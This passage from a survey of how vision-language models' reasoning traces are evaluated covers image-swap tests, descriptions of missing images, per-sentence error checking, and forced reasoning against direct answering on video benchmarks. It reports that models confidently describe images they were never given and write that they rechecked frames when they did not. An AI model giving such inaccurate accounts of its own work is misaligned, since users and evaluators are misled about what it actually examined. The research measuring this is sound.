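The reasoning-trained (Thinking) versions usually stayed with what they had written about the old image, even when they wrote that they were checking again. The instruction-tuned versions followed the new image more often. The tendency to stay with the old description grew as the researchers kept a larger share of the old trace. This is strong evidence that the written text can override the image in these models, consistent with the wrong-thought tests in the previous section.

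The last column shows that the models could still use the new image. When the user asked the largest Thinking model to look again in a new turn, with the whole old trace still in place, it recovered nearly all its accuracy. Shi and colleagues link the difference to how much the model attends to the image.

Images don't normally change in the middle of a response, and the models had no indication that these would. Shi and colleagues partly answered this objection by swapping the image at points where a model had written "wait" or something similar on its own, and accuracy was about the same or lower. The experiment still measures only what happens when the trace and image conflict, not how often they conflict. A sentence like "I checked the frame again" is therefore poor evidence that the model used the frame to verify anything.

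### Descriptions of images that were never supplied

The 32B model objected to the baseball game, but models often raise no objection in a simpler case, when the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about an image without supplying one. On average, the models described details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions common in benchmark prompts raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

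The descriptions looked like ordinary visual reasoning, and many led to correct answers. Across six benchmarks, including Video-MME, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average without any visual input. Removing an image differs from supplying the wrong video, because the wrong video gives the model something to object to. Still, a detailed visual trace is weak evidence that the model used the video, especially if the model describes the kitchen just as confidently without seeing any frames. Testers therefore need responses generated without the video for comparison.

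### Changing medical images and questions

When the image in a medical question is changed, the text of the response changes much more often than the answer. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 400 questions, once with the original image and once with a changed one. The full responses were identical in only 0.3% of cases, but the answers were the same in 51.8%. A tester who looked only at the wording would greatly overestimate how much the answers depend on the image.

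*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026), an earlier paper with three of the same authors, also counted visual claims. For three versions of the same model, 68% to 74% of responses made a visual claim that wasn't in the question. In 38% to 43% of responses, the model made such a claim and its answer stayed the same when the image changed. The paper calls these cases hallucinated visual reasoning. That term is too strong, because the claim may be true of the original image even if the answer doesn't depend on it. Some answers should also stay the same, since a question like "Is the liver normal?" can have the same answer for two patients.

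It is also unclear how the image was changed. The two papers report matching figures for the base model, but *Beyond Accuracy* describes a random image from the same benchmark, while the later paper describes the original image cut into patches and scrambled. An unchanged answer means something different in each case, since a scrambled scan provides no evidence for a different answer.

Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, changed both the image and the text of questions about chest X-rays. They scored the explanations of six models for clinical fidelity, causal attribution (whether the explanation credits what influenced the answer) and confidence. Four radiologists also rated explanations to check the scoring.

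They report agreement as Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two raters put all the explanations in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Tau-b was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and 0.091 for confidence. All three values lie within the range of agreement among the radiologists. This is not very reassuring for confidence, because it implies that some of the radiologists barely agreed with each other either.

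The closed models scored 25.0% on attribution and the open ones 1.4%, although some open models were just as accurate. The fidelity scores were closer, at 36.1% and 31.7%. Changing the text altered the explanations more than changing the image did, and explanations that acknowledged a planted cue were not necessarily grounded in the X-ray. These results fit the earlier findings on planted cues. Even 25.0% is a low attribution score, so a clinician could not rely on these explanations to learn what had influenced a diagnosis.

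### Judging each visual statement

Changing the input shows whether a trace responds to it, but a trace can respond and still be wrong. Checking each statement in the trace tests for such errors directly. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) first divide a trace into sentences and label each as perception or inference. Perception sentences describe the image, and only they can be checked against it. In one example, the model must decide which of two solutions contains more solute. "Solution A has 5 solute particles" and "Solution B has 4 solute particles" are perception. The conclusion that A contains more is inference, and it can follow from the counts even if one of them is wrong.

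The judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, describes the image before it labels the sentences, which slightly improved its agreement with people. The error rate is

false perception sentences / all perception sentences.

Uppaal and colleagues applied this to four 7B reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They also tried to correct the traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the first false sentence, the original model rewrote it with the image in view, and the trace continued from there. The table gives the results before and after correction.

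| Model | Benchmark | False perception sentences | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |

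Of the four models compared on MMVP, the most accurate has the highest error rate and the least accurate has the lowest. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they do show that measuring accuracy can't replace checking the trace.

Correcting the false statements raised accuracy in most cases, but OpenVLThinker lost three points while its error rate fell by four fifths, so the evidence on how much these statements matter is mixed. The results also depended on the detector. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B was the detector for ThinkLite-VL on MMVP, the error rate still fell to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 32.0%. The lower error rates may also overstate how well the method works. Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 agreed almost perfectly on which sentences were false, so a trace corrected using one model's judgments would usually pass the other's check, whether or not a person agreed.

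Agreement with human annotators was lower. Two authors annotated 300 responses, and agreement was measured by intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect. Claude 4 reached 0.93 for the number of perception sentences and 0.69 for the number of false ones. On the science questions, the correlation for false perception sentences was 0.56, below the 0.6 that Uppaal and colleagues treat as acceptable. These correlations compare only the counts per response. If the judge marks the second sentence as false and the human marks the third, both report one error and appear to agree. Checking whether the judge finds particular errors would require comparing the labels sentence by sentence.

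### Comparing a trace with reference steps

An error rate also doesn't measure omissions, so a trace can leave out everything important and still contain no false statement. *VCR-Bench* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing the model's steps with a reference solution. The benchmark has 1,034 questions about 859 videos. Gemini 2.0 drafted the reference steps and people checked them. GPT-4o splits each model's trace into steps and matches them against the reference.

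Recall is the share of reference steps that the trace contains. Precision is the share of the trace's steps that are correct, leaving out those that the reference can't settle. The overall score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference for the kitchen question has four steps. The trace gets three of them right, adds a false step about a towel, and mentions the wallpaper, which the reference doesn't cover. Recall is 3/4. Precision is also 3/4, because the remark about the wallpaper doesn't count. The remark would be ignored even if it were false, so this method misses some errors that a judge with access to the video could catch.

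InternVideo2.5-8B's results show why recall matters. Its perception steps had 98.4% precision but only 6.9% recall, because it wrote very little. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's had 53.4% precision and 31.7% recall. A score based only on false statements would rate InternVideo2.5 as almost perfect, but its perception F1 was 12.9, compared with 39.8 for Qwen. InternVideo2.5's answers were still slightly more accurate (33.0% against 30.4%).

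Across the 19 models, the overall reasoning score correlated with answer accuracy (r = 0.89). Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that good reasoning is critical to good answers. But the correlation compares whole models, and a stronger model may be better at both reasoning and answering. It does not show that, within one model, answers with better traces are more often right, so it need not conflict with the MMVP results above.

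The correlation also depends heavily on the highest- and lowest-scoring models. The five closed models scored high on both measures, and two open models scored below 20 on reasoning and below 10% on accuracy. Among the remaining 12 open models, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.36. A narrower range normally weakens a correlation, but a tester is most likely to be choosing between models in this range, and for them neither the reasoning score nor accuracy is a good guide to the other.

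*MINERVA*, by Nagrani, Menon and colleagues, presents a benchmark of 1,515 five-option questions about 223 videos, with reference traces that people wrote from scratch. The traces average 92 words, and nearly all give timestamps. Text-only models given only the questions and options scored close to the 20% expected from guessing, so the answers are much harder to guess from the text than those in Video-MME. The best video model in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 66.2% right, and people got 92.5%. *VLX-VR* (2026), which presents a video reasoning system, still uses the benchmark.

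Raters scored model traces against the human ones for four kinds of error: misperceiving something, looking at the wrong part of the video, reasoning badly from what was seen, and leaving out necessary steps. Almost every model was weakest at finding the right part of the video, followed by perception. Models scored higher on logic and completeness. Qwen2.5-VL and VideoLLaMA3 had nearly the same accuracy, about 35%, but clearly different reasoning scores.

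One question is about how many cars pass outside while a man in a navy sweater vest speaks for the first time. He speaks from 0:05 to 0:48, and 11 cars pass. A model placed his speech at around 7:15, wrote that it could see 11 cars, and chose the correct answer. This response would pass the consistency check, since the trace leads to 11. Comparing the timestamp with the reference reveals the error without anyone watching the video.

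Nagrani and colleagues also had a language model score the traces on the same criteria. Its scores correlated with the human scores at above 0.3 on all four criteria, which is enough to compare models over many questions but too weak to judge individual cases. Giving a judge the video as well as the reference trace slightly reduced agreement, perhaps because the relevant details were harder to find among so many frames.

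## Comparing forced reasoning with direct answering on video and image benchmarks

Evaluators need to know whether requiring a reasoning trace makes a model's answers better or worse. To test this, they run the model twice on the same questions with the same frames, changing only whether the prompt requires reasoning or asks for a direct answer.

### Three video models under two prompts

*VideoAuto-R1* (Liu, Zhuge et al., 2026) compared reasoning with direct answering on Video-R1, Time-R1 and VideoChat-R1, three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL by reinforcement learning. Every model received at most 256 frames and 16,000 visual tokens per video. The direct prompt asked for an answer without an explanation, and the reasoning prompt was each model's own default.

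The table gives scores in percent, first with direct answering and then with reasoning. The first four benchmarks measure accuracy. On Charades-STA, the model predicts when a described event starts and ends, and the score is the overlap between the predicted and true intervals divided by the total time they cover together. If the event lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model predicts 12 to 24, the overlap is 8 seconds out of 14, or 57%.

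| Model | Video-MME | LongVideoBench | MMVU | Video-MMMU | Charades-STA | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (direct only) | 66.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 10 |
| Video-R1 | 64.6 → 64.3 | 59.5 → 59.4 | 65.6 → 65.4 | 51.4 → 52.4 | 42.0 → 34.9 | 18 → 386 |
| Time-R1 | 65.9 → 63.8 | 60.0 → 58.3 | 65.1 → 64.7 | 53.0 → 54.1 | 56.6 → 58.8 | 9 → 138 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 65.7 → 63.9 | 60.1 → 58.2 | 65.6 → 65.4 | 52.3 → 55.7 | 58.5 → 59.9 | 4 → 126 |

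Reasoning lowered every score on Video-MME, LongVideoBench and MMVU, and raised every score on Video-MMMU, which tests academic subjects. Some of these differences could easily be chance, such as Video-R1's loss on Video-MME, which is about 8 of the 2,700 questions. Time-R1's loss there is about 57 questions, which is significant by McNemar's test unless more than about 845 questions, nearly a third of the benchmark, changed between right and wrong.

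Video-MMMU has 900 questions. VideoChat-R1 had a net gain of 30 correct answers, which is statistically significant if no more than 234 answers changed between right and wrong. Video-R1 and Time-R1 gained only 9 and 10. The gains in all three models add a little evidence, but the models share a base model, so their results aren't independent.

On Charades-STA, where models locate events in video, reasoning raised the scores of VideoChat-R1 and Time-R1, which was trained for this task, but lowered Video-R1's score by seven points. These results don't fit a simple division between perception and reasoning, because locating an event seems to be a perception task and reasoning still helped two of the models.

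The Qwen2.5-VL row shows why the weights have to stay fixed. On Video-MME, Video-R1 with reasoning scores 1.7 points below Qwen2.5-VL answering directly. Of that gap, 1.4 points come from the difference in weights, because Video-R1 scores that much lower even when both models answer directly. Only the remaining 0.3 points come from the prompt.

### Short traces and long traces

Forced reasoning can mean a few sentences or several hundred words. *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Videos* (Zhong, Hu et al., 2025) tested both on nine video benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced both the direct answers and the answers preceded by a short trace, with only the prompt changed. The long traces came from Video-R1, so those results also reflect different weights.

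They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the correct format, and tested both prompts again. They also tested both prompts on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Arrows in the table point from direct answering to short reasoning, and the last row is the plain average.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training | Qwen3-VL-8B | Video-R1, long trace |
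|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 55.5 → 52.8 | 56.9 → 55.4 | 60.3 → 57.5 | 54.9 |
| MVBench | 63.2 → 55.2 | 64.0 → 65.2 | 66.8 → 63.5 | 64.9 |
| MLVU | 55.4 → 47.3 | 57.7 → 58.4 | 58.2 → 52.7 | 58.9 |
| LVBench | 34.2 → 32.2 | 36.9 → 36.0 | 35.8 → 32.7 | 35.4 |
| LongVideoBench | 52.5 → 47.5 | 54.3 → 54.4 | 56.2 → 52.7 | 54.6 |
| EgoSchema | 52.5 → 53.3 | 55.7 → 53.1 | 63.1 → 62.8 | 47.6 |
| Video-Holmes | 35.7 → 32.1 | 38.6 → 40.0 | 40.7 → 37.4 | 39.4 |
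| Video-TT | 35.2 → 31.4 | 38.5 → 40.1 | 39.6 → 34.7 | 39.9 |
| MMVU | 63.4 → 55.2 | 63.7 → 65.0 | 66.4 → 67.0 | 62.4 |
| Average | 49.7 → 45.2 | 51.8 → 52.0 | 54.1 → 51.2 | 50.9 |

Before the extra training, a short reasoning trace lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores by 4.5 points on average and by as much as 8 on some benchmarks. These losses are larger than those of the three reasoning-trained models above. Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 3 points. After the training, the average difference between the two prompts disappeared.

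Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the original model contains the knowledge needed to answer but isn't adapted to answering after a short argument. The recovery after training supports this, but it doesn't show that the model learned to reason better, because the training also rewarded the required format. If some of the original losses came from answers the scoring program couldn't find, better formatting would reverse those losses too.

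Long traces had no clear advantage. With short traces, the trained model beat Video-R1 on seven of the nine benchmarks, but mostly by less than a point. Video-R1 took about 25 times as long per response as direct answering and 7 times as long as short reasoning.

The choice of video frames affects scores more than the choice between forced reasoning and direct answering. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.5% on Video-MME with direct answering when Zhong and colleagues used at most 16 low-resolution frames. It scored 66.0% in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, which used up to 256 frames. A reasoning score from one paper and a direct score from another can therefore differ by ten points because of the frames alone.

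### Which video questions gain and lose

Luo and colleagues compared forced-reasoning and direct-answer prompts on ten video benchmarks, using the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Video-R1. Reasoning often lowered accuracy, particularly on benchmarks that depend on quick perception, such as Video-MME. Fan and colleagues found no gain from written reasoning on Video-MME.

Luo and colleagues also examined the 20 subtasks of MVBench separately, because a total score can hide opposite effects. Reasoning lowered accuracy on questions that call for a quick visual judgment, such as detecting a change of scene, but raised it on counting movements or actions, where a model can write down each event as it goes. They attribute the losses to reasoning traces that drift from what the video shows.

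The fourth open model tested, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, did not write a reasoning trace when told to. Anyone running this comparison should check that the model writes one, because if it ignores the instruction, its two scores will be similar whether or not reasoning affects its performance.

Luo and colleagues stress that GPT-4o answered a considerable share of questions better directly than with reasoning. That share alone doesn't show that reasoning did harm overall, because it has to be compared with the share that GPT-4o answered better with reasoning. Running the direct prompt twice with random sampling would also help show how many answers change by chance.

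Chance also affects the open models' results. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly when they sampled 20 reasoned responses and took the most common answer. A single response depends on one reasoning trace, whereas a vote better approximates the model's most probable answer across possible traces. Part of the loss under reasoning may therefore come from sampling only one response. For a fair comparison, a tester would also have to sample 20 direct answers and take the most common.

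### Mathematics gains and image counting loses

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison for still images. It tested 22 models on 12 kinds of task and ran both prompts on the 14 models that had no special reasoning training, from Gemma-3-4B to GPT-4.1. The table shows the tasks for which it reports an average change.

| Task | What the model has to do | Questions | Average change with reasoning |
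|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve problems with diagrams | 200 | +6.1 points |
| Several images | Compare or connect images | 200 | +4.9 |
| Science | Answer university-level questions | 200 | +2.9 |
| General knowledge | Combine the image with outside facts | 200 | −3.3 |
| Visual grounding | Give the coordinates of a described object | 300 | −4.6 |
| Counting | Count the objects in an image | 200 | −4.8 |

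For one model, 4.8 points is about ten of the 200 counting questions. The averages over 14 models are steadier than any single result, but every model answered the same questions, and all the counting questions come from one collection of artificial scenes. Jin and colleagues sampled only one response per question, with some randomness.

In one example where reasoning helped, four angles of x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2 together form a straight line, and the task is to find x. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 168 directly. With reasoning, it added the fractions to get 15x/12 = 180 and gave the correct answer, 144. The image supplies the four labels, and the rest is algebra, which is easier to do in written steps.

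In another example, the model has to find the missing number in a hexagon. GPT-4o gave the correct answer, 3, when it answered directly. With reasoning, it tried sums of opposite pairs, sums of three in a row and averages, and settled on 6. It then answered 8 "as per some additional checks", though no visible step leads to that number.

On logic and algorithmic puzzles, larger models tended to gain accuracy from reasoning, while smaller ones gained little or lost accuracy. A result from a 7B model is therefore weak evidence of how a much larger one will respond to the same prompt.

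A difference between the tasks may explain why forced reasoning hurts counting in images but helps with counting movements on video. All the objects in a still image are visible at once, while movements happen one after another and a written tally can keep track of them. When a model lists objects, however, it usually takes the length of the list as the answer, so leaving out an object makes the count wrong. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven of the nine objects in a scene and answered 7, and the list made the wrong answer look careful. This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it directly.

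Some of the loss in visual grounding may come from the format of the answer. In the example Jin and colleagues give, InternVL3-38B gave the box as a list of four numbers when answering directly and as named corner coordinates when reasoning. A scoring program written for one format could mark a good box in the other as wrong.

Jin and colleagues also broke problems into steps that need the image and steps that need only text. Models scored about 20 points higher on the text-only steps. This fits the pattern in the table, since written reasoning mostly helps with what remains after the model has read the image correctly.

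### Videos that reward working things out

Liu and colleagues examined the Video-MMMU questions that models got right with reasoning but wrong without it. Most were about mathematics or physics, such as questions on a lecture in which someone derives a result on a blackboard. The relevant symbols are easy to see, but the answer takes several steps of deduction. These videos resemble the image problems on which reasoning helps, and a benchmark made mostly of everyday clips would contain few of them.

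*VideoReasonBench* (2025) was built to require more of this kind of work. Its videos show a series of operations on something only partly visible, so the model has to keep track of a hidden state. A larger thinking budget improves accuracy on this benchmark. Video-MME has few questions that need written reasoning, so its results alone don't show that such reasoning is useless for video.

*VideoAds*, a benchmark of advertisements, ran a different test, though its result is sometimes grouped with these. GPT-4o's score rose from 61% to 70% when it received reasoning steps written by people. This shows that the model can use good reasoning when someone supplies it, but not that it would gain from writing its own, which might contain errors about the video. Steps written by a person can also mention a detail that the model had missed, in which case part of the gain comes from better perception.

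### More reasoning in models of late 2026

The models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, apart from a few later versions. Research on late-2026 models has focused more on how much they should reason than on whether they should reason at all. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text and symbolic tasks.

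*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) reports a similar result on harder questions. Its benchmark has 522 questions about what an image or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. GPT-6-astra, the best of 25 models, solved 53.6% at its highest reasoning effort, while people solved 93.1%. Raising the reasoning effort improved scores only modestly.

The 25 models used an average of about 4,000 reasoning tokens per question. Gemini-3.8-flash used 10,407 and solved 41.6%, while Claude-Opus-5.5 used 1,496 and solved 44.6%. Across all 25, the correlation between reasoning tokens and accuracy, calculated from the published figures, was about −0.05. The length of a model's reasoning therefore didn't predict its accuracy on these questions, though any one model might still do better or worse if it reasoned more.

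Guo and colleagues attribute 53% of 8,573 failed attempts to perception, 41% to wrong inferences about things that the image or video doesn't show, and only 5% to faulty logic. This may explain why extra reasoning did so little. If a model misreads which way a person is facing, reasoning longer from that mistake is unlikely to correct it.

Neither result compares reasoning with direct answering. Raising effort from moderate to high shows what additional reasoning adds to a model that already reasons. Such a test would not reveal whether the first few sentences of a trace help a great deal or do harm. The losses that Zhong and colleagues measured with short traces may or may not persist in the newest models.

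### How one format can change a ranking

Benchmarks usually report one score per model, so the choice of prompt also affects how models rank. Among the three models from the first comparison, Time-R1 leads on Video-MME with direct answering, followed by VideoChat-R1 and Video-R1. With reasoning, the order reverses. The order also reverses on LongVideoBench, where VideoChat-R1 goes from first to last and Video-R1 from last to first. The gaps are small, at most 1.3 points, but leaderboards often rank models on gaps of that size.

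A larger reversal appears between Qwen3-VL-8B and the version of the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Zhong and colleagues trained. Qwen3-VL-8B scores higher on eight of the nine benchmarks with direct answering, but on only three with short reasoning. On MLVU, it goes from leading by 0.5 points to trailing by 5.7. Which model a tester would conclude is generally better therefore depends on whether the test requires direct answers or short reasoning.

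Testing a model in just one format can also understate its ability. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 55.4% of the MLVU questions correctly when it gives only a letter, but 47.3% with a short trace. VideoChat-R1 scores 52.3% on Video-MMMU when it answers directly, but it can solve some of the questions it misses if it writes out a few steps.

Giving every model the same prompt can favor some models, because the prompt may resemble one model's training and not another's. Reporting scores for both forced reasoning and direct answering avoids this problem. If only one score can be reported, the tester can let each model use its better format, but should choose that format on separate questions, because picking the higher of two scores on the test itself would reward chance differences.

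### Reasoning only when the first answer is uncertain

Reasoning helps on some questions but takes time on all of them, so Liu and colleagues trained VideoAuto-R1 to reason only when needed. The model gives an answer, writes a reasoning trace, and then answers again. When in use, it can stop after the first answer if its confidence in that answer is high enough.

To measure confidence, the software takes the probability that the model gave to each token of its first answer and averages the logarithms:

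s = (1/L) × Σ log pᵢ,

where L is the number of tokens in the answer and pᵢ is the probability of token i. The system stops if s is at least log 0.97. For an answer of one letter, the model must have given that letter a probability of 97% or more. In the kitchen example, if the model gives B a probability of 99%, the response ends there. At 80%, the model goes on to write a trace and a second answer.

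The model can also skip the first answer by writing "Let's analyze the problem step by step" in its place, and the system then always continues to the second answer. The training rewards make this worthwhile only for hard questions. A response in the right format earns 1 point, a correct first answer adds 0.9 and a correct second answer adds 1.1. Skipping the first answer adds 0.3 if the second answer is correct.

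| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3.0 |
| Declined | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 2.1 |
| Right | Wrong | 1.9 |

If the second answer will be right either way, a first guess with probability p of being right adds 0.9p on average, while declining adds 0.3. Declining therefore gives a higher reward on average when p is below one third. A blind guess among four options has a one-quarter chance of being right, so the rewards favour declining when the model can only guess blindly. They also favour correcting a wrong first answer over changing a right one to a wrong one.

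Every full response contains one answer given before reasoning and one given after, so their accuracy can be compared. These figures are for the version built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. MVP is a benchmark of near-identical video pairs, and a model scores on a pair only if it answers correctly for both videos.

| Benchmark | First answer | Second answer | With the stopping rule | Questions on which it continued |
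|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 67.3% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 40% |
| MVBench | 70.9% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 25% |
| MMVU | 69.3% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 28% or 39% (the paper gives both) |
| Video-MMMU | 54.6% | 58.7% | 58.6% | 51% |
| MVP | 39.0% | 39.8% | 39.4% | 44% |

The stopping rule kept nearly all the benefit of reasoning and cut the average response from 91 tokens to 44. As in the first comparison, reasoning helped substantially only on Video-MMMU. Some of that gain may come from questions on which the model declined to guess. If the scoring counts those as wrong first answers, first-answer accuracy is lower than the accuracy of ordinary direct answering would be.

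Low confidence shows that an answer is doubtful, but not that reasoning will improve it. The system went on to reason on 40% of the Video-MME questions and gained nothing. On Video-MMMU, it did so on about 459 of the 900 questions and gained about 36 right answers, or one for every 13 questions it reasoned through. Liu and colleagues report that the rule caught 94% to 100% of the questions on which reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one. The rule therefore missed few chances to correct an answer, but a system that always reasoned would catch 100%, so this figure doesn't measure how much reasoning was wasted.

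They also tried training a model to choose whether to reason. It reasoned on 1% of Video-MME questions and 31% of Video-MMMU questions. When they made it reason on every question, it scored 54.8% on Video-MMMU, below the 55.4% it got without reasoning. So even on Video-MMMU, the benchmark that most favours reasoning, the benefit depends on how the model was trained.

VideoAuto-R1 gives its first answer before the trace, so, as with the answer-first prompt, the trace can only have influenced the second. When the two answers match, the trace may only justify the first, and the prompt encourages this by telling the model to repeat an answer it believes to be correct. A changed answer is better evidence that the trace had an effect, but the model might have changed its answer simply because it had to answer again. A tester could check this by replacing the trace with filler before the second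 answer.

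## Why forced reasoning can lower accuracy on perception questions

Several models answered perception questions that require little deduction, such as which object a woman picks up in a video, less accurately when they had to write out their reasoning. Luo and colleagues attribute this loss to "visual thinking drift", in which the written reasoning stays fluent and logical but no longer matches the video.

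### How one invented detail spreads

When a model writes the first step of a trace about the kitchen clip, it has only the question and the video. By the tenth step, it also has nine steps of its own text. If the model wrongly writes in step four that the woman reaches for a towel, "She dries her hands" becomes a likely next step, and D, the towel, becomes a likely answer. Each step follows sensibly from the last, and nothing makes the model check the towel against the frames again.

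In an example from Luo and colleagues, a hand bends a piece of paper, and the model must choose whether the hand is bending or straightening it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes that the paper is already bent and that the hand seems about to straighten it, then picks "straightening". Video-R1 writes "Wait, let's consider the other options" and then makes the same mistake.

Luo and colleagues express the idea as a formula for the next token:

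p(next token) ∝ exp(language term + visual term).

The language term depends on the text so far, and the visual term depends on the video. In practice, the language weights are reportedly much larger than the visual ones. The model's attention, which sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, also reportedly shifts towards the model's own text as the trace grows.

They assert both claims without measuring either. The formula is also a simplification, because a model like Qwen2.5-VL passes visual tokens and words through the same layers and has no separate visual weights to compare. The formula is best read as a hypothesis about how much influence the video has.

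If the hypothesis is right, reasoning should lower scores most on benchmarks that test for invented details. Luo and colleagues' results on two such benchmarks are mixed. Reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 51.8% to 44.1% on VideoHallucer but raised it from 64.5% to 67.3% on EventHallusion. GPT-4o's scores changed by less than two points on both.

### Small errors over many steps

Luo and colleagues also argue that longer traces fail more often. If each step is wrong with probability ε, the probability that a trace of T steps contains no error is

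(1 − ε)^T ≈ 1 − Tε.

With a per-step error rate of ε = 0.02 and T = 20 steps, the exact probability of an error-free trace is 0.67, so about a third of such traces would contain an error. The approximation 1 − Tε gives 0.60. Luo and colleagues conclude from the approximation that failures grow linearly with length, but that conclusion holds only while Tε is small. At 50 steps, the approximation gives 0, while the exact value is 0.36.

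The formula assumes only that ε, the chance of an error at a step when no earlier step has one, is constant. One invented detail can still lead to others, because what happens after the first error doesn't affect the probability of having none. If attention to the video fades, ε rises along the trace and the formula overestimates the chance that a long trace is free of errors.

Self-correction is a bigger problem for the argument. After Lyu and colleagues planted a false statement, models recovered on about half of the photographs, although Luo and colleagues call recovery from an invented detail "nearly impossible". If models corrected half of their own errors, the effective error rate would be 0.01 per step, and 82% of 20-step traces would contain no uncorrected error. Half is a rough guess, since models may treat their own errors differently from planted ones.

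Not every step affects the answer. A false remark about the wallpaper, for example, doesn't change what the woman picked up. If only 5 of the 20 steps bear on the answer, the chance that all five are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

The formula applies equally to algebra, where forced reasoning usually helps, so it can't explain by itself why perception questions are different. One possibility is that statements about the image become less reliable as the trace grows. A simpler one is that written steps help enough in algebra to outweigh the errors they introduce, but help little on perception questions, where they still add a risk of error. This second explanation doesn't require the model to use the image less as the trace grows.

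### What the gain from voting suggests

Luo and colleagues found that voting over 20 reasoned responses improved performance. They infer that the reasoning traces are unstable and that a single trace can easily go wrong.

Suppose a question has two options and a model's traces reach the right one 60% of the time. A vote over 20 independent traces, with ties broken at random, is right about 81% of the time. If that 60% falls to 40%, the vote is right about 19% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy when errors are scattered, but not when most traces make the same mistake, which voting makes worse. The overall gain from voting suggests that drift, if it is the cause, usually varies from one trace to the next.

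However, voting would also reduce random slips in logic or arithmetic, so the gain shows that some errors are unstable, but not that they are visual.

### Fading attention and contradictory descriptions

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of drift inside the models. Their benchmark has 3,000 pairs of nearly identical photographs. In 2,000 pairs, one object has changed colour, moved or disappeared, and the other 1,000 pairs have two to five such changes. General knowledge helps little in finding the changes, so the model has to compare the images.

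For each single-change pair, 12 models answered two questions: whether the pictures are the same, and whether they are different. Answering "yes" to both is a contradiction. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, and Claude-4.5-Haiku on 16.5% and 37.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 23.0% on the easy pairs to 12.2% on the hard ones because it missed more changes, calling 76.0% of the easy pairs and 90.1% of the hard ones "the same".

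On the pairs with several changes, the models first counted the differences and then described them. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% for how close its counts were to the true number, but only 58.3% of its descriptions matched a real difference. A model can give the right count without having found the right changes, so gaps like this don't establish Lv and colleagues' interpretation that the model fails to put into words what it sees. The second prompt also repeated the model's own count as a fact ("There are two differences in the picture"), which encourages the model to invent a difference to match that count.

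Lv and colleagues then tracked attention in Qwen2.5-VL. In the early layers, much of the attention that could have gone to the images went to the system prompt, and attention to the images fell further as the model generated text. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports this decline in Qwen2.5-VL, especially on tasks with several images.

Fading attention to the image doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, though. Lv and colleagues found that attention declined more steeply on MathVista's mathematics problems, which written reasoning tends to help with, than on their own image pairs. Once a model has copied the numbers from a diagram into its trace, it may no longer need the diagram.

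Lv and colleagues also compared the model's internal states while it answered the two opposite questions. In the consistent examples they show, the states had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in every layer (1 means the same direction). In the contradictory examples, the similarity fell to about 0.83 in the middle and later layers. The drop appeared in the feed-forward parts of the layers, which transform each token separately, not in the attention parts. They conclude that the feed-forward parts can override weak visual evidence. But the model's states would probably differ between two contradictory descriptions whatever caused the contradiction, so this comparison doesn't identify the cause.

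Lv and colleagues' intervention, SAGE, provides stronger evidence. It boosts attention to the image, weakens the feed-forward parts when they conflict with it, and favours words that depend on the visible details. SAGE raised the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions that matched a real difference from 29.5% to 33.7%. Most descriptions were still wrong, so either these mechanisms account for only a small part of the errors or the method corrects them poorly. Lv and colleagues also didn't compare reasoning with direct answering, so their results don't measure how much accuracy the model loses by writing false descriptions.

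### Stopping the reasoning early

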